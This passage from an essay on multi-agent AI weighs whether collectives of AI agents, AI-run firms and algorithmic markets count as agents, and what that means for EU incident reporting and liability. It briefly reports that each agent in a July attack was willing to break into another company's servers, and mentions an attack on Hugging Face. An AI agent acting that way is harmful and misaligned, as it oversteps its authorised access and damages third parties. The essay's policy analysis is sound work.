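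Their harbour shows why this approach is attractive. If a day's catch is worth £2,000 and the authorities catch one offender in four, any fine above £8,000 makes turning back more profitable on average. Whoever sets the fine does not need to know whether the fleet is an agent. The hospital manager could similarly limit how many night appointments any ward receives. But the approach needs someone in charge of the environment, and an open network may have nobody in that role. A shared environment also creates a risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that many agents may read the same code or the same popular website, so one change could alter the behaviour of all of them.

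### Against treating complex systems as agents

Max Ramsahoye, in *Against Agents & Alienation*, objects to talk of collective agents in general, such as calling the state a Leviathan, blaming destructive competition on a demon called Moloch, or describing civilisation as a superorganism. He accepts that these descriptions help us think about very large systems, but says that no such agents exist and that people risk taking the descriptions literally. They then treat human-made systems as outside powers and give them priority over living human beings.

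Ramsahoye's claim that none of these agents exist is too hasty. It may be right about Moloch, since competition doesn't represent the world or have a procedure for making decisions. But a state does represent the world and has such a procedure, and Ramsahoye gives no argument against List and Pettit's account of why that could be enough to make it an agent. He also says that we project such agents into existence by talking about them, but if that works, some of them do exist. For example, a company exists partly because people treat it as existing, and it can still bring lawsuits.

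His point about harm does not depend on any of this. If a town's shops close, residents can vote out the council that sets the rents and parking charges. Blaming "Moloch" for making the shop owners compete on price makes it seem that nobody did anything and that nothing can be done.

The usual reply is that looking only at individuals misses what they do together. Social Europe compares the EU's AI Act, which focuses on evaluating individual models, to the rules for banks before the financial crisis. Regulators checked whether each bank was sound. But when a sound bank sells assets to protect itself, it lowers their price and weakens other banks that hold the same assets. If all of them sell, they can cause a crisis.

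*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) identifies a similar gap in the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents. The draft assumed that each incident would be a single event caused by one system. But when pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another, prices rose without any explicit coordination. In simulations of shared fisheries and pastures, language models used up the resource faster by interacting, until the whole system collapsed. No single AI system failed in these cases, so it is unclear who would file a report.

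Some gaps in the law have nothing to do with collectives. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property or the environment could plausibly fit the attack on Hugging Face, and that would be just as true if a single agent had carried it out.

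Ramsahoye and his critics can both be right, because a group can produce a collective effect without being a collective agent. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single human or automated agency is the cause. Bank regulators now test how banks would cope with the same shock, without assuming that the banking system has goals. Their rules apply to particular banks, since only a bank can obey them. AI regulators could do the same by requiring each developer to test its agents in large groups and alongside other companies' agents.

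Testing single models would still be worthwhile. Each agent that joined the July attack was willing to break into another company's servers. A test of one agent might have revealed that, but it would have been less likely to reveal how far the agents could get by working together.

### Three cases

| | Is it a collective agent? | Is it useful to call it one? | Does it do harm to call it one? |
|---|---|---|---|
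| Independent chatbots that give similar advice | No | Slightly, as a warning against counting one opinion many times | Yes, if people take the advice for a joint verdict |
| A firm run largely by AI agents | Usually | Yes, for those who deal with it from outside | Only if it hides what the directors arranged |
| A market of agents with different owners | No, though some of its members may be | Rarely | Yes, because it hides the owners' choices |

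Suppose ten thousand homeowners separately ask their chatbots whether to fix their mortgage rates, and nearly all the chatbots say yes. The chatbots have not communicated, so if one received news that rates were about to fall, the others would still give the same advice. Baronchelli cites a 2025 study, *Artificial Hivemind*, which found that different language models often give similar answers. Models can do this without communicating, and similar training explains it better than a hivemind does. It also points to a better remedy, which is to get advice from somewhere else.

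Agreement between chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a chatbot is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If five chatbots with independent errors all say yes, the odds that they are right are 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the five always agree because they learned from the same sources, the odds are only 4 to 1. Someone who thinks of these five as a single adviser will trust them the right amount, even though they are separate systems. Someone who thinks that "the AIs have decided" may give their agreement far too much weight.

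A firm run largely by AI agents is different because it has aims, records and commitments that survive changes of staff. Calling it an agent is usually true, unless one AI agent directs all the others. It is also useful, because a supplier who wants to know whether the firm will pay on time would learn little from its agents' messages to one another. Even the directors may not know how the work gets done. Ethan Mollick, a professor who teaches managers, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to design organisations for AI agents as carefully as they build companies, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. OpenAI set the goals for its Navier–Stokes agents and a model carried the best ideas between groups, but within each group the agents shared information as they saw fit.

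Describing a firm as an agent is harmful when directors use the description as an excuse. If forced labour is found in the firm's supply chain, "the company chose the supplier" may be true, but people also need to know that the board handed purchasing to AI agents in March and has not reviewed it since.

A market of agents with different owners can look purposeful when nobody in it wants the result. Baronchelli recalls that in April 2011, two Amazon booksellers were using algorithms that followed each other's prices, and an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping. Suppose the first seller always charged slightly less than the second, and the second always charged about a quarter more than the first. Both prices would rise by roughly a quarter each round, and a $40 book would pass $20 million in about 60 rounds. Saying the market wanted a higher price would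 have predicted the direction correctly, but only someone who knew the two rules would see that a price limit on either seller would have stopped the rise.

Finding the rules is much harder with thousands of agents. Anita Srinivasan's *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one company's agent can pass work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. No person chose that combination, and the company that started the work may not know which other agents took part. Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require records of these exchanges. If prices rose across a market, an investigator could use the records to find out whose agents had raised them, and the owners could no longer blame the market.
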